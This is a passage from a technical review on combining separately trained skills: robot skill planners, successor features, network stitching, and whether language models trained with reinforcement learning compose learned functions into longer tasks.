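The planner searched for a sequence of skills that would reach the goal and filled the gaps between them with ordinary collision-free movements. After each skill, a detector used the wrist cameras to check for the expected contact. If the contact was missing, the system observed the scene again and made a new plan.

Chen and colleagues also tested good but unfamiliar grips by replacing the learned grasps with grasps from general-purpose software. On the real robot, every attempt to hand over a cup then failed, mostly after the robot had picked it up. With a scripted grasp from above, the robot succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts at a simulated threading task and 7 of 20 at an assembly task. This is better evidence of a mismatch between skills than the artificial joint changes in ManiUnit, because the first skill had done what it was supposed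 to do and the next still couldn't continue from there.

The longest tasks had plans of 19 and 21 steps, but some of those steps were plain arm movements rather than learned skills. The 21-step plan used the same handover skill three times to put three rolls of tape in a basket. The 19-step plan combined three different two-armed skills: handing over a cup, wiping it, and packing a screwdriver into its case.

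On the real robot, the researchers compared their system with π0.5, which they trained further on the same demonstrations. They made 20 attempts for each figure, some with objects placed as in training and some with objects spread over a larger area. Success rates are in percent:

| Task | Familiar placement: planner | Familiar placement: π0.5 | New placement: planner | New placement: π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
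| Handing over an object | 100 | 100 | 95 | 20 |
| Packing a screwdriver | 80 | 60 | 80 | 10 |
| Putting a cup in a sleeve | 80 | 85 | 75 | 25 |
| Cup, sponge and screwdriver | 55 | 70 | 50 | 10 |

With new placements, the planner led π0.5 by 75 percentage points on the simple handover but by only 40 on the long task in the last row. With familiar placements, π0.5 did better on the long task, although with 20 attempts that difference could be chance. The planner's advantage would have been greatest on the long task if it came from splitting the task up. The planner mainly helped the robot deal with objects in new places, which is useful on tasks of any length. The comparison also didn't test training on whole tasks, because the demonstrations for the long task covered its three skills separately, with 20 for each.

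Joining the skills also lowered the success rate. Packing the screwdriver worked in 80% of attempts on its own and wiping the cup in 100%, and the robot almost always managed to hand over an object. If the joins had caused no failures, the sequence would have succeeded about 80% of the time, but it succeeded 55% of the time.

One reason may be the other objects on the table. The researchers trained one version of the screwdriver skill with the cup and sponge removed, and another with everything in view. In the long task, the robot succeeded in 35% of attempts and completed 10.35 of the 19 steps on average with the first version, compared with 50% and 15.30 steps with the second. With the first version, it often sat idle while inserting the screwdriver, probably because of the extra objects. A success rate of 50% over 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 70%, so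 the gain in success could be luck, but the robot also got considerably further through the plan. Engineers who train a skill separately still have to know which objects will be present when the robot uses it.

Training the skills separately made it possible to fix a failure without demonstrating the long task again. With four unfamiliar objects on the table, success on the long task dropped from 50% to zero. Five additional demonstrations of each skill, recorded among clutter, raised it to 55%.

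Planning also slows down as tasks get longer, however. Finding a first plan took about 3 seconds with one roll of tape and 36 seconds with three. In a simulated task where objects blocked the robot's way, the time rose from 9 seconds with no obstacle to 146 seconds with three. Chen and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. They say the same of the amount of data that end-to-end learning would need to cover every possible sequence of skills, but they did not measure that growth.

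### Keeping a whole-task policy in charge

A planner that assembles a whole task from separate skills has to account for every step, including walking from room to room. Wei and colleagues gave the planner a smaller role. They trained one policy, which they call the task policy, on complete demonstrations and another, the skill policy, on the manipulation segments alone. The task policy controlled the robot by default, and the planner handed selected stages to the skill policy.

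They helped the task policy because it receives only the overall instruction, and different stages can look the same. When making microwave popcorn, the robot faces a closed microwave door twice. The first time it has to open the door, and the second time, with the popcorn already inside, it has to switch the microwave on. The skill policy avoids this confusion because it receives an instruction for the current step, such as "press the radio".

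The comparison covered two activities, turning on a radio and putting three soda cans in the trash. Both policies started from the same pretrained π0.5 weights. When each had to carry out single operations, these were the success rates in percent:

| Starting position | Task policy | Skill policy |
|---|---|---|
| As demonstrated | 60 | 84 |
| Base moved | 56 | 76 |
| Joints changed | 32 | 76 |
| Average of the three | 49.3 | 78.7 |

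The skill policy performed better throughout, and its lead was largest where the starting position was least familiar. So training on short segments didn't make it more dependent on a particular start. But the skill policy had both narrower training data and a more precise instruction, and the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. If only the instruction helped, developers could give that instruction to a single policy and would not need a second one.

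For whole activities, the planner had to choose when to switch between the task policy and the skill policy. One classifier used the robot's recent joint positions to predict whether it was walking or handling something. A second classifier predicted the type of operation, and a search through videos of training demonstrations supplied the exact instruction. The planner called the skill policy only if the first classifier indicated that the robot was handling something and the other two methods gave the same operation. Otherwise the task policy stayed in control.

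With this arrangement, success at turning on the radio rose from 4% to 24%, and at clearing the cans from 4% to 12%. Over 100 attempts in all, successes rose from 4 to 18. This gain is far smaller than the results for single operations might suggest. Clearing three cans takes at least three pickups and three placements. At the skill policy's average success rate of 78.7%, a robot would get all six right in about 24% of attempts, but it finished the task in only 12%. Navigation and planning errors presumably account for much of the difference. On the radio task, the skill policy pressed the button in 80% of its separate tests, but 76% of complete attempts failed.

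### A stronger policy for the whole task

The task policy in that experiment was weak, which left a lot of room for improvement. The main case against combining skills comes from *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), in which a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a policy on complete demonstrations of household activities from a later edition of the same benchmark. The policy contains a vision-language model, a record of recent movement and a component that predicts what the scene will look like next, but no library of skills.

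The researchers object to judging each step by its immediate result. A robot that drops an object may pick it up again with a grip that makes the later placement impossible, so the recovery counts as a success but the task fails. Success criteria for single operations, like ManiUnit's, would not detect this problem, whereas a demonstration of the whole activity includes grips that suit the later steps.

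On 50 activities, the policy met 57.55% of the goal conditions on average. The winner of the 2025 competition, which combined learned control with hand-written rules for moving between stages, scored 26.05%. The two figures come from different editions of the benchmark and different training set-ups, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of dropping the rules.

The higher figure also depends on a form of separate training. A single policy shared by all 50 activities met 45.22% of the conditions, and the researchers reached 57.55% by specialising copies of it for individual activities. They kept each activity whole, which supports their point that later steps depend on earlier ones, but not the broader idea that one network trained on everything is best.

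On the full set of 100 activities, the specialised policies completed 40.60% of attempts. The complete system added a language model that monitors for failures, tools that examine the scene, and a small network that adjusts the robot's movements based on the resulting advice. With these additions, the completion rate rose to 45.40%. The paper's figure of 88 activities solved at least once comes from the complete system, so it does not measure what training on whole tasks achieves by itself. The figure is also generous, because the evaluation included ten attempts per activity, or 1,000 in total, and a robot that succeeds only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

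The correcting network also has a mismatch between training and use. The researchers froze the main policy and trained the network on moments in good demonstrations where the policy's proposed movement differed from the expert's. The robot never carried out those proposals, so the network learned from states in which nothing had yet gone wrong. In use, it has to start from states that follow a real failure, a gap the researchers acknowledge.

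Neither team tested whether a separate skill policy would help a whole-task policy this strong. The correction agents added 4.8 percentage points, which suggests that outside help is still useful but matters less as the main policy improves.

### From simulation to real robots

Joining two skills seems to require more training mainly when the robot can't pause between them. Chen and colleagues' robot could put an object down between two skills, look at it again and pick it up in a familiar grip, so the skills didn't have to change. The same approach would work for much of the bottle task, since the robot can set the closed bottle on the table before opening it. A player can't pause in the middle of a dribble because the ball keeps moving, so Xu and colleagues had to train both a new policy and an old one. Skills that already share ordinary postures don't need a planner or more training.

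The joins that needed the most training also have the least evidence from real robots. Xu and colleagues worked only in simulation, where the shooting policy can always use the ball's exact position to judge a state. A real robot would have to make that judgment from camera images. Chen and colleagues consider it hard to estimate such values from images, and instead used a simpler check of whether the gripper is touching the object. Wei and colleagues tested a skill from an exactly restored state, which would also be hard to do in a real kitchen.

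Chen and colleagues' success rates in simulation and on a real robot are closer than one might expect. With objects moved and rotated, their robot inserted a peg in 88% of simulated attempts. The real robot succeeded in 75% to 95% of attempts at the three shorter tasks with new object placements. These figures don't measure how well simulated skills transfer, because the tasks were different and the real skills came from real demonstrations. When the researchers leaned the objects against a support, the real robot's success at putting the cup in its sleeve fell to 40%, partly because a single depth camera gave a noisy picture of the scene.

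Training on whole tasks does not remove the problem of unfamiliar states on real robots. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a robot made pour-over coffee, which took about four minutes per run. When the robot failed at either of two steps with the paper filter, the policy on its own recovered in 14 of 100 attempts at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. Adding a small network that took account of what the robot had just tried raised these numbers to 94 and 82.

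## Network experiments: joining value functions and internal layers

A robot can run its skills one after another, or it can combine two networks to make the same decision. One method compares the networks' value functions at every step and takes the action with the highest estimated value. The other method joins their layers, so that the first network processes the camera image and the second turns the result into motor commands.

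### Scoring old skills against a new goal

A value function Q^π(s, a) gives the discounted total reward that a robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. It is specific to one reward function, so the old values no longer apply if engineers change the goal, even though the policy moves the robot exactly as before.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by splitting the reward into parts. Each step has several measurable features φ, such as the distance covered or the amount of coffee collected, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

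$$r = \phi \cdot w = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The weights w express what the robot should care about. For any policy, a network can learn how much of each feature to expect in future, whatever the weights are. These expected totals are the policy's successor features:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\!\left[\,\sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma^i\, \phi_{t+i+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

The value of the policy under any weights is then

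$$Q^{\pi}_w(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

Successor features can be learned with ordinary value learning by treating each feature as the reward. When the goal changes, engineers only have to supply new weights, and one multiplication gives the value of every old policy under the new goal.

Generalised policy improvement uses those values to combine the policies. For each possible action, the program calculates the value of taking that action and then following each old policy, and it picks the action with the highest value:

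$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

If the values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every old policy from every state. Taking the best action once and then returning to the best old policy is at least as good as following that old policy throughout, and choosing again at the next step can't make the result worse.

Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, illustrate the method with a commuter who can stop at two cafes. Cafe A has three stars for coffee and five for food, and cafe B has five for coffee and three for food. Suppose that the agent knows two policies. The direct policy goes from home to cafe A and on to the office, a distance of 4. The scenic policy goes through a park to cafe A, then to cafe B and the office. To complete the arithmetic, assume that cafe A is 2 from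 home and 2 from the office, that the way to it through the park is 6, and that the way from cafe A to the office by cafe B is 4. On a day when the agent is hungry, distance has a weight of −1.5, and coffee and food each have a weight of 1. At home, the agent compares four values:

| First step | Then the direct policy | Then the scenic policy |
|---|---|---|
| To cafe A | −1.5 × 4 + 3 + 5 = 2 | −1.5 × 6 + 8 + 8 = 7 |
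| To the park | −1.5 × 8 + 3 + 5 = −4 | −1.5 × 10 + 8 + 8 = 1 |

The direct policy earns 2 if followed from start to finish, and the scenic policy earns 1. With the combined policy, the agent walks straight to cafe A, continues to cafe B and earns 7. If it were in a great hurry, with a weight of −5 on distance, it would take the direct route all the way and score −12, the same as the better of its two policies. The agent needs no extra training for either day.

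In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid with ten objects, each either coffee or food. The agent learned one policy for seeking coffee and another for seeking food. The researchers then gave coffee a positive weight and food a negative one. The combined policy immediately did well at collecting coffee while avoiding food, although the agent had never practised avoiding anything, because the successor features of the coffee policy also recorded how much food the agent would pick up along the way. An agent that learned the new task from scratch by Q-learning started far behind but eventually overtook the combined policy. Barreto and colleagues suggest using the combination as a starting point for further learning, which would probably reach the same final level sooner.

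### Where the guarantee runs out

The combined policy is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the old ones, not to be the best possible policy. For example, an agent that knew no route from cafe A to cafe B would never visit both in that order, however hungry it was.

The new reward also has to be a weighted sum of features that the agent already tracks. Barreto and colleagues point out that this excludes no reward in principle, because a designer can make the reward itself a feature. But the designer has to do so before the agent learns its successor features. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the need to choose features in advance as one of the method's two main limitations, because they may miss something important. For example, if the features don't include spilled water, no choice of weights will make a robot pour carefully.

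Tasks with several dependent steps are harder still. Suppose the bottle robot has one skill for filling the glass and another for putting the bottle back on the shelf, and should earn a reward only if it does both. A weighted sum of "glass full" and "bottle on shelf" can't express this, because it also rewards doing just one. Engineers could add "both done" as a feature, but every value would then start at zero, because the pouring skill never returns the bottle and the other skill returns it with the glass still empty. Generalised policy improvement evaluates taking one action and then following one old policy, while this task requires many actions of one skill and then many of the other. The combined policy would still do at least as well as either skill alone, but each of those scores zero.

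The 2016 theorem also assumes that actions have the same effects in the new task as in the old ones, so it doesn't cover a heavier bottle or a slippery floor. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends the guarantee to environments whose behaviour is a weighted mixture of known components, but adds two terms to the bound. These terms disappear if the new environment behaves exactly like the old ones.

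Learned values are never exact either. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the guarantee becomes

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the possible loss is 20 times the error, and with 0.99 it is 200 times. Long tasks need a factor close to 1, because with a lower one a reward at the end has almost no value at the start. The bound is a worst case, and ordinary policy improvement with a single policy has the same penalty. Still, the guarantee is weakest for the long tasks on which separately trained skills are supposed to replace end-to-end training.

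### Why layers from two networks do not fit

Generalised policy improvement leaves each network intact, whereas stitching connects the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. Connecting them directly usually fails, even if both networks learned the same task perfectly. Suppose the lower layers of network A produce the numbers (3, 0) for a bottle and (0, 3) for a glass, while those of network B produce (0, 3) for a bottle and (3, 0) for a glass. Each network's upper layers were trained on the numbers from its own lower layers, so a network that joins A's lower layers to B's upper layers labels every bottle a glass.

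The same can happen with any reversible change of code. Let f be the lower part of a network, g the upper part and M an invertible matrix, which might rotate, stretch or reorder the list of numbers that passes between them. Then

$$g\big(M^{-1}\,M f(x)\big) = g\big(f(x)\big)$$

so a network with lower part Mf and an upper part that first undoes M gives exactly the same answers as the original. The loss is the same for both, and which code a network ends up with depends partly on its random starting weights. An engineer who could find M⁻¹ would only have to insert it between the two parts.

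In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak froze two trained image recognition networks and used gradient descent to train a single linear layer connecting the lower part of one to the upper part of the other. When the networks differed only in their random starting weights, the stitched network's error was at most about 3 percentage points higher than that of the network that supplied the upper layers. When one network had been trained on labelled pictures and the other on unlabelled pictures, the difference was at most about 5 points.

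To check whether the trained layer between two networks was enough by itself to make the combined network perform well, Bansal and colleagues also stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network. The error was high, especially when the untrained part was large, so the linear layer could translate a good representation but not make up for a missing one. They also found that stitching in lower layers trained on more data improved a weaker network.

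These results strongly support the claim that separately trained parts can be made compatible. But Bansal and colleagues used stitching to compare what networks had learned, and the stitched network did a task that at least one of the networks it was built from could already do. It also gave only one answer per picture. A robot's action changes what the robot sees next, so a small error in translating between parts can lead to a larger one.

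### Exchanging robots and tasks

Five years earlier, Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, had built exchangeable parts for simulated robot arms. A task module g processed information about the task, such as a camera image of some coloured blocks. A robot module f combined the result with the arm's joint positions and produced the motor commands:

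$$\text{action} = f_{\text{robot}}\big(g_{\text{task}}(\text{task observation}),\ \text{robot observation}\big)$$

With ten robots and ten tasks, 20 such modules could in principle cover 100 combinations.

In the first experiment, three robot arms learned to reach for blocks of four colours. The researchers trained 11 of the 12 combinations of arm and colour and held back one, a four-joint arm reaching for the black block. When they joined the robot module for that arm to the task module for that block without further training, the arm ended on average 0.17 units from the block. It ended 1.27 units away with a random network, and 2.04 units away when the same robot module was joined to the task module for another colour. A similar test in which the arm had to push a block also succeeded, with an average distance of 0.29 compared with 1.31 for a random network.

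Pulling a drawer was harder, and the newly combined network failed at first, but it was a good starting point for more training. Without reward shaping, it learned the task faster than a new network trained with shaping, while a new network without shaping never learned it. Modules from other tasks had replaced the hand-written reward for reaching towards the drawer. Advocates of separate training hope for this benefit on long tasks, in addition to saving samples.

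However, Devin and colleagues trained all the combinations of modules at the same time rather than training each module separately. Each module had to work with several others, so the modules developed a common code. To encourage this, they kept the connection between modules narrow and randomly switched off some of its units. They acknowledge that in practice several robots might have to learn simultaneously.

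Jian, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Stitching*, trained the networks in separate runs. They found that even runs with the same robot and task, but different random seeds, produced codes that were roughly rotated copies of one another. Their solution was to describe each situation by how similar it is to 128 fixed reference situations, or anchors. If e(s) is the list of numbers that the task module produces for situation s, the robot module receives

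$$\big(\cos(e(s), e(a_1)),\ \ldots,\ \cos(e(s), e(a_{128}))\big)$$

where cos measures the angle between two lists. Turning a sheet of paper doesn't change the angles between arrows drawn on it, so networks with rotated codes produce the same similarities.

As with the drawer, stitching mostly provided a better starting point for further training. In simulation, new combinations of robot and task succeeded in only 2% to 27% of attempts without further training, and a version of the method without anchors did slightly better on three of the eight combinations. On a real arm that had to push a cube, the stitched policy succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts, while both comparison networks failed every time. Extra training in simulation raised this to 15 of 20, and five more hours on the real robot raised it to 18. The comparison networks reached 12 and 11 after the same training.

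Exchanging cameras worked better. In *Perception Stitching* (2024), Jian, Lee and colleagues trained policies on human-style demonstrations until each succeeded every time with its own two cameras, and then moved the part that processes one camera's images from one policy to another. These are the average success rates in percent over seven kinds of change, such as a blurred lens or a different viewing angle:

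| Task | Original policies, new cameras | Stitched without alignment | Stitched with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 26 to 27 | 7 | 91 |
| Opening a door | 27 | 4 | 60 |

Only the robot's view of the task changed in these tests. Exchanging the part without alignment worked worse than using the old policy with the wrong camera. Even with alignment, performance on the door task was 40 percentage points lower than with the original policies and their own cameras.

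### Aligning networks that are already finished

Networks trained with anchors fit together because their developers agreed on a format beforehand. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, took ordinary networks without a common format and estimated a translation afterwards. They used an affine map, which multiplies one network's code x by a matrix and adds a constant:

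$$\tau(x) = Rx + b$$

Estimating R and b required pairs of images that show the same situation to both networks. These pairs were made by recolouring images or by replaying the same actions in two versions of a game. For instance, a pair could show the same bend in a road on a green and on a red background. Standard linear algebra then gives the map that best matches the two codes, and neither network needs more training.

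Ricciardi and colleagues tested this on CarRacing, a driving game, by joining encoders (the layers that process the image) to controllers (the layers that choose the action) from different training runs. Some controllers had learned a different version of the task, such as driving slowly. Average scores ranged from 626 to 859 with the map and from −49 to 351 without it. The lowest scores with the map mostly came from encoders trained with a more distant camera. They describe the results as comparable to end-to-end training, but their results table for this game includes no end-to-end scores.

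For LunarLander, in which the player lands a spacecraft, they do give those scores:

| Encoder's background | Controller's background | Joined directly | Joined with the map | Trained end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | −413 | 19 | 221 |
| White | Red | −390 | 8 | 221 |
| Red | White | −444 | 52 | 192 |
| Red | Red | −403 | 33 | 192 |

The map prevented the worst crashes, but the stitched networks still scored far below those trained end to end. In the first row, both parts were trained on the same task with the same background, but in different runs, and the score still fell from 221 to 19. With controllers trained for weaker gravity, the stitched networks scored −242 and −204, hardly better than without a map. These figures contradict the paper's general conclusion that the method comes close to end-to-end performance.

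The translation itself looked accurate. After alignment, the codes for matching images had an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.99 across the two games, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that landing is so sensitive that a slight mismatch throws the spacecraft off course. If so, engineers have to run a stitched controller to judge it, because its parts can match closely on recorded images and the controller can still fail.

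The approach has other limits that its developers acknowledge. An affine map may be too simple if two tasks differ greatly, matching images are hard to collect where chance plays a large role, and results from these two games don't establish how well the method would work on a real robot.

### New combinations and longer tasks

In all of these robot and game experiments, the parts came from networks that had already learned a complete task, usually end to end. The new network then did a variant of a known task with a different arm, camera, background or speed. Reusing parts this way can save a lot of training when a company has many robots or changes its cameras. But it doesn't shorten any task, so if a robot never earned a reward for the whole bottle task, engineers would have no successful network to take parts from.

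Stitching also replaces part of one network with part of another, whereas the bottle task needs several complete skills. Suppose engineers join the encoder of a bottle-opening network to the controller of a pouring network. They could easily get matching images by giving both networks the same pictures. But opening a bottle doesn't require locating the glass, so the encoder may discard the glass's position, and if so, no map between the networks can restore it. Even with a perfect encoder, the stitched network would only pour, and one made from the pouring encoder and the opening controller would only open bottles. To get a robot that does both, the engineers would still have to run the two policies in sequence, or merge them into one model by combining their weights or by distillation.

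## Controlled experiments: whether language models combine skills they have learned

A language model can hold many skills in one network, so developers don't have to run two policies in sequence or translate between their layers. It is less clear whether a model that has learned each skill separately can combine them in a long task it has never practised. If it could, developers would only need to train short skills, for which attempts take little compute and results are easy to check.

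Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether a language model combines skills it has learned. A model that solves a problem involving both probability and geometry may have combined two skills, or its pretraining data may have included a similar problem, and outside researchers usually can't search that data. Researchers therefore invent tasks that are unlikely to appear in any earlier text. They teach the model each skill themselves, so they know which skills it has and which combinations it hasn't been trained on.

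### Twenty-five functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built such a task from 25 short programs that transform a string of letters. The programs have names like func_16, which reveal nothing about what they do. In fact func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so it turns "bottle" into "botle". Suppose that func_9 appends a reversed copy of the string, and that func_12 replaces the vowels a, e, i, o and u with the digits 1 to 5. A problem with three nested functions could then be func_12(func_16(func_9("bottle"))), which a model has to work out from the inside:

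| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| func_9 appends the reversed string | bottleelttob |
| func_16 removes repeated neighbours | botleltob |
| func_12 replaces vowels with digits | b4tl2lt4b |

A model that applied func_16 before func_9 would get b4tl22lt4b, which has one digit too many and earns no reward. Guessing the right string is practically impossible.

Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the single functions, the atomic skills of this experiment. They gave the model 50,000 problems with one function each, included the function's code in the prompt, and collected ten attempts per problem. After discarding the problems that the model always solved, they kept about 116,000 correct solutions. They then deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce the solutions, so it had to remember what each function did from its name alone. Training a model on its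 own correct answers in this way is called rejection fine-tuning.

In the next stage the model never saw the code again. It practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for exactly the right string and 0 for anything else. One version practised single functions, another practised pairs, and a third practised both. The researchers split the 25 functions into two groups, used one for this practice and tested the model on combinations from the other. The model knew every function in the test, but it had never practised combining those functions. These are the success rates in percent:

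| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | At most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

The model that practised single functions got about 90% of them right. If it had applied three functions in a row with independent errors, it would have solved about 73% of the problems in the last column. It solved almost none, so small errors adding up can't be the main reason it failed. In more than half of its attempts at these problems, it ignored the nesting and analysed only one function, and in more than a third it misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model no longer ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining failures were mistakes within a single function.

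Some of this gain could come from undoing a habit learned in the first stage. That stage used only solutions to one-function problems, which may have taught the model to look at one function whatever the question, even though Llama had presumably seen plenty of nested functions in ordinary code. But rejection fine-tuning on pairs should have broken such a habit too, and it left the pattern of failures almost unchanged. This may be because rejection fine-tuning uses only the correct attempts, while reinforcement learning also makes the failed ones less likely.

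The model that had practised pairs also solved about 15% of problems with four functions, up from 1%. Since it had never practised more than two, it must have learned something general about nesting. Its success rate still roughly halves with each added function. If that continued, the model would solve about 0.2% of problems with ten functions.

The ability to combine skills also carried over to the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, which none of the models had practised by reinforcement learning. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills in the first stage solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. It solved about 20% after extra practice on single string functions, and 35% after practice that included pairs of them. A model that had practised the pairs but never learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely. Practice at combining skills therefore seems to help on a new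 task, but only if the model already has the basic skills for that task.

### The dispute over pass@k

These results contradict a well-known claim about reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning makes a model find correct answers more reliably but doesn't let it solve anything new. If they are right, training a model on a long task can't teach it to combine skills in a way it couldn't already, however good the reward.

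Their evidence depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of this is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the original model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, its average score on a single attempt, pass@1, is 1%, but its pass@256 is 92%. If reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%. The usual score, pass@1, would show a large improvement even though the model can now solve only one of the problems.

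Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Training a model on the output of a stronger one did extend what it could solve.

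A large k makes lucky guesses more likely. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the original model had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. The overall pattern was the same for programming problems, where a lucky guess hardly ever passes all the tests. The possibility of guessing therefore weakens their findings only slightly.

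Yuan and colleagues instead attribute Yue's pattern to the choice of problems. They argue that if a model can already solve most of a benchmark with enough attempts, reinforcement learning on it doesn't require the model to learn anything new. In their own experiment, the gap between the models narrowed with more attempts on problems with one or two functions, as Yue had found. On problems with five functions, the gap widened from 4 percentage points on one attempt to about 25 on 1,024. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, more attempts should have narrowed the gap there too.

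Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, found a similar result with a different invented task, in which a model rewrites strings of symbols by fixed rules. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning, performance improved early and then levelled off.

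An overall score can also hide gains on some problems and losses on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems during training. The model became able to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but as training went on, losses on other problems increasingly cancelled these gains. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the original model's, while training on easier groups could lower it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on earlier training. It mainly made the model more reliable if the model had already studied solutions to the same questions; otherwise, the model's score improved at 32 attempts as well as at one.

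Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, show most clearly what reinforcement learning could and couldn't add. They relabelled the numbers in a small system of arithmetic so that a model with 1.5 billion parameters couldn't rely on what it knew. It had to calculate the result of a series of operations, or work out which number a series had started from. Three versions of the model first studied solutions that reasoned forwards, backwards, or in a direction chosen at random. All three then solved about 80% of problems with two to five steps. After reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps, the forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%, but the mixed version reached at least 95% because it learned which direction suited each problem.

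Neither of the weaker versions discovered the other direction. In this experiment, reinforcement learning selected and improved strategies the model already knew, but produced no new ones. That fits Yuan's results better than it first appears, because Yuan's model also needed every function before it could learn to nest them. Yue's claim seems too strong as a general rule. In both experiments, though, reinforcement learning depended heavily on what the model had learned before, which is consistent with Yue's claim and matters for long tasks.

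### When one operation changes the input of the next

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, models practised operations on five data structures, the formats in which programs store information, including arrays, which are ordered lists. An atomic task has one operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3] because positions count from 0. A composite task might continue by deleting position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. A model that skipped the deletion but did the second insertion correctly would answer [1, 5, 2, 4, 3].

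The researchers trained one copy of a four-billion-parameter model only on atomic tasks and another only on composite tasks. They trained both on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested them on lengths up to 30. The gap between the two copies grew as the combinations became more complex. Atomic training helped slightly on chains that repeated a single operation. It helped little or not at all on chains that mixed insertions and deletions, and two models from other developers gave the same result. The hardest tasks required the model to merge separate branches of calculation. On these, the copy trained on atomic tasks did each operation almost perfectly, but its score on whole problems soon fell to nearly zero as they got longer. The copy trained on composite tasks did substantially better, though its score also fell sharply with length.

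Composite training improved performance on single operations about as much as atomic training did. But both copies trained for the same number of steps, and a composite task contains several operations, so the second copy got more practice in total. That could explain why it improved about as much on single operations. The extra practice can't easily explain the results on the hardest tasks, because the first copy already performed the individual operations almost perfectly and more practice at them would have made little difference.

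The paper also explains mathematically why a low error rate on atomic tasks guarantees so little. If ε is that error rate and a composite task has T steps, the chance of failure is at most

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\epsilon$$

where C_T measures how well atomic practice covers the situations that arise along the chain. At best, C_T equals T, so with an error rate of 1% a chain of ten steps fails at most 10% of the time. But suppose that one kind of input, such as an almost empty list, makes up 1% of atomic practice and occurs in every chain. Then C_T is at least 100 and the bound guarantees nothing. A model can be right on 99% of atomic tasks and still fail every time with an almost empty list, and so fail every chain. The simulated basketball player's jump shots had the same problem with unfamiliar starting positions.

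The reverse bound is much easier to satisfy. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the result, a model that does well on composite tasks must usually get the first step right. Practice on composite tasks therefore limits the error on single operations, at least for inputs like those at the start of a chain.

The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked solutions written by a program. The supervised model did well at the lengths it had practised but much worse at longer ones, while the performance of the model trained with reinforcement learning fell less. But composite training helped only modestly with tasks that needed skills the model lacked, such as calculations in several dimensions.

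### From five steps to six

The longest invented tasks come from Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*. Their model had to make a target item, such as a magic potion, by combining materials over several turns. Some recipes needed the products of others, and the starting materials included useless items. The researchers trained the model from random weights on written examples of this task, so it had no earlier knowledge at all. Short tasks took one to five steps, middle-length tasks six to eight, and long ones nine or more. Each figure is the percentage of tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts:

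| Training examples | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 93.12 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| All short, 5% of middle | 93.75 | 51.88 | 1.25 |
| All short, 50% of middle | 93.75 | 54.58 | 1.46 |
| All short and middle, 5% of long | 91.25 | 47.29 | 11.46 |
| All short and middle, 50% of long | 98.54 | 90.00 | 78.54 |

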